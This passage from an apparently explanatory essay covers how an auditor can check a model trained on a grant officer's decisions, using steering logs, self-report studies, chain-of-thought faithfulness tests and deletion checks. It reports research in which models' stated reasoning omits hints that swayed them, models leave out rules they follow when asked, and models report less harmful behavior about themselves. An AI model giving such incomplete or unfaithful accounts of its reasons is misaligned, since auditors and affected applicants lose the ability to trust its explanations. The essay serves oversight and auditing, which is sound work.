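Another approach is to train a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model answer questions about what it learned, as in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025). Earlier tests used behaviors that researchers had implanted. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects instead. They measured how compliance with harmful requests had changed in 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, then trained adapters to report the change.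 The adapters worked to some extent on models and types of harm they had not seen. Detecting unfairness to theatres this way would first require measuring it in many other fine-tuned models.

### What a logged vector tells an auditor

A steering log gives the exact layer, strength and vector (a few thousand numbers), so anyone with the same model can reproduce the effect. But a label such as "caution" records only what the builder meant the vector to do.

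To look for the vector's meaning, the auditor can translate it into words, as Minder and colleagues did with their differences. In their tests, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training, so the reading can be quite ambiguous. The auditor can also measure how far the vector overlaps with persona vectors for known traits. If the builder used VISTA, the auditor can see where the vector falls on VISTA's main axis, such as religious traditionalism.

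The auditor can't tell from any of this what the vector did to the theatre's application, because the same vector affects different cases differently. To find out, the auditor has to rerun the application with the strength at zero. If the verdict consistently changes from "reject" to "approve", the vector caused the rejection. The auditor still can't tell from the log which of the officer's past decisions gave the vector that effect.

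### Asking the model about itself

Asking the model how it decides would be much simpler. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on data that contained only risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, studied how little training a model needs to describe its own learned behavior. They trained Gemma 2 9B to prefer gambles, such as an even chance of a large reward, to smaller certain rewards. They then asked it questions such as whether it preferred risk or safety. Every answer fitted the training, even when they trained only a rank-1 adapter on a single layer. Adding one steering vector to the original model had the same effect.

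This result could be explained without self-knowledge. A vector that makes a model favor "risk" when choosing between gambles could also make it favor the word "risk" when describing itself. The vectors for risky choices were almost unrelated to those for writing insecure code, so the study found no sign that the model has a general ability to report on itself.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a test much closer to the officer's case. They invented 100 people, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as between apartments or refrigerators. Each person gave random weights *w* to five attributes and always chose the option with the higher total

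*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅*x*₅

where *x* is the option's score on each attribute. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 50 choices by each person without showing it the weights. They then estimated the weights it was really using by fitting a formula to its new choices, and separately asked it to state them.

| GPT-4o | Correlation between stated weights and those in use |
|---|---|
| Before any fine-tuning | 0.10 |
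| Fine-tuned on the choices | 0.54 |
| Also trained to report weights for other invented people | 0.74 |

The highest correlation researchers have found for people describing their own weights is about 0.80, so the trained model came fairly close. Before that extra training, the stated weights explained only about 29% of the variation in the real ones. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the model introspects. Training on the choices may just have taught it to give matching descriptions.

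An auditor who can run the model can test it instead of relying on its description. The researchers measured the real weights from 50 choices per invented person, and an auditor could do something similar by giving the officer's model pairs of invented applications.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models to predict their own behavior in nine tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure in different school subjects. The predictions correlated only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing a model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.28. The models also reported less harmful behavior when asked about themselves than when asked about AI in general.

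A model can follow a rule and still omit it when asked what rules it follows. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained a small model to leave five common ingredients, including garlic and butter, out of its recipes. With ordinary fine-tuning, the share of dishes with none of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. When the model was asked what it avoided, its answers named an average of 0.16 of the five, down from 0.48 before training. The officer's model might likewise apply a rule about overheads but omit it when the auditor asks.

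The evidence that models can describe their own tendencies accurately comes mostly from models trained heavily on one simple tendency. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), for example, models described themselves as more harmful after training on harmful data and less harmful after corrective training, but the effect was weaker and less consistent when the harmful data was code. A model trained on a grant officer's record learns many tendencies at once, so its description of itself is best used as a list of things to test.

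### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The theatre will probably receive a few sentences explaining why the model rejected it. Researchers test such explanations by adding a hint to a question. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model's written reasoning cites the hint as an influence.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Depending on the model, that reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. For hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, the average was 53.9%. These rates are approximate, since different ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

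A simpler keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. The auditor therefore needs the full reasoning, because the short explanation sent to the theatre is more likely to leave out an influence. If a colleague had told the model "I assume we're rejecting this one", the explanation might mention only the budget.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that people trust written reasoning more than they should, because it can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, as in a long calculation. On other tasks, a model may reach its answer early and keep writing. A model can probably judge many grant applications without working through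 the reasons, so its written reasoning may usually be less reliable on this task.

The auditor can test a stated reason by changing the factor given as decisive, a method discussed in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026). If the stated reason for rejecting the theatre was its 22% overheads, the auditor changes the figure to 10% and reruns the application 20 times. If the model rejects it just as often, overheads probably weren't decisive. The result isn't conclusive, because a second fault in the application may be enough to cause rejection. The probability of approval, if the auditor can get it, is more informative than the verdict, since it can rise even when the verdict stays the same.

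An auditor can't safely rely on asking the model what would happen. In an example from *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both said that a small edit to a math problem wouldn't change their answer, but it changed from 623 to 622.

### Recording which answers enter a prediction

A builder can also make decisions easier to trace from the start. In August 2026, Deng, Ye and Candogan published a pipeline for this in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*. It predicts whether people in the *Twin-2K-500* panel would buy a product at a given price. A language model reads the questions and proposes factors that might matter, then finds each person's earlier answers about them. The pipeline keeps a factor only if

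accuracy with those answers − accuracy without them > 0

Two of six factors remained: reluctance to spend, based on four survey answers, and a taste for unusual brands, based on three. A written rule specifies when each factor applies and which way it should shift the prediction.

In one example, the product was store-brand chicken wings at $12.98. The person's answers showed a strong dislike of mainstream brands, which the rule counted towards "no". Their answers about spending conflicted, so the rule ignored them. The prediction was "no", which matched the person's answer. The same model predicted "yes" when its prompt contained the full survey.

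The pipeline was also more accurate overall. Deng and colleagues tested it on 30 new people and 20 new products, using answers from two rounds of the survey. It scored 62.3% and 62.6%, compared with 57.3% and 55.8% for the full survey. People agreed with their own earlier answers 85% of the time.

But the trace may explain less about the person than it seems to. Deng and colleagues also trained a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no tests, on the product details and the same seven survey answers. It scored 65.8% on the second round, and its predictions did not change when they swapped in other people's answers. So a rule that in effect ignored the person did better than the pipeline. A second tree, which used summary scores for the two factors, scored 68.5% with the person's own scores and 65.2% with other people's, so the factors did contain some personal information. Both trees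 had an advantage over the pipeline because they learned directly from people's purchase answers.

The record shows which answers the model received and the rule it was given for using them. Deng and colleagues warn that it doesn't show the model's internal computation, and the model could have not followed the rule. The distance rule described earlier is easier to verify because an auditor can repeat the final step by hand, although the scores used in that step still come from a model.

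### Deletion and consent

If the officer leaves the foundation and asks it to stop using her judgment, the builder can delete her profile if it is in a prompt, and the model will judge the next application without it. But copies remain in the logs, which the auditor needs if an applicant complains. The foundation should agree with her beforehand how long it will keep the logs.

A private adapter is almost as easy to withdraw. Agarwal switched off the recipe adapter during training to get the original model back for comparison. If the builder has merged the adapter into the weights, the foundation needs a saved copy of the original model. The foundation can withdraw a steering vector by deleting it.

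Her influence is harder to remove from a shared system. If her verdicts helped train a model for many officers, or a hypernetwork that makes adapters or vectors, they changed weights that everyone's predictions depend on. Deleting her name or the numbers specific to her stops the system from imitating her on request, but it leaves those changes in place. The sure way to remove them is to retrain without her record. Further training or a new instruction might suppress what the model learned from her without erasing it, much as the line xAI added suppressed Grok's association with Musk.

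To check that an officer's prompt, private adapter or vector has been removed, the auditor can run old applications through the model with the randomness turned off. The outputs should match those of the original model. If she was one of several officers used to train a shared model, there is no model to compare it against unless the builder also trained one without her. The auditor could test whether the shared model still predicts her verdicts better than those of similar officers it never learned from, but a negative result wouldn't prove that nothing remains.

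Deleting the profile may not honor her request. The foundation still has the 200 applications and her verdicts, and a builder could make a new model from them in an afternoon. Her consent therefore has to cover whether the foundation may use those files to imitate her again and whether it may keep other models trained on her model's verdicts.
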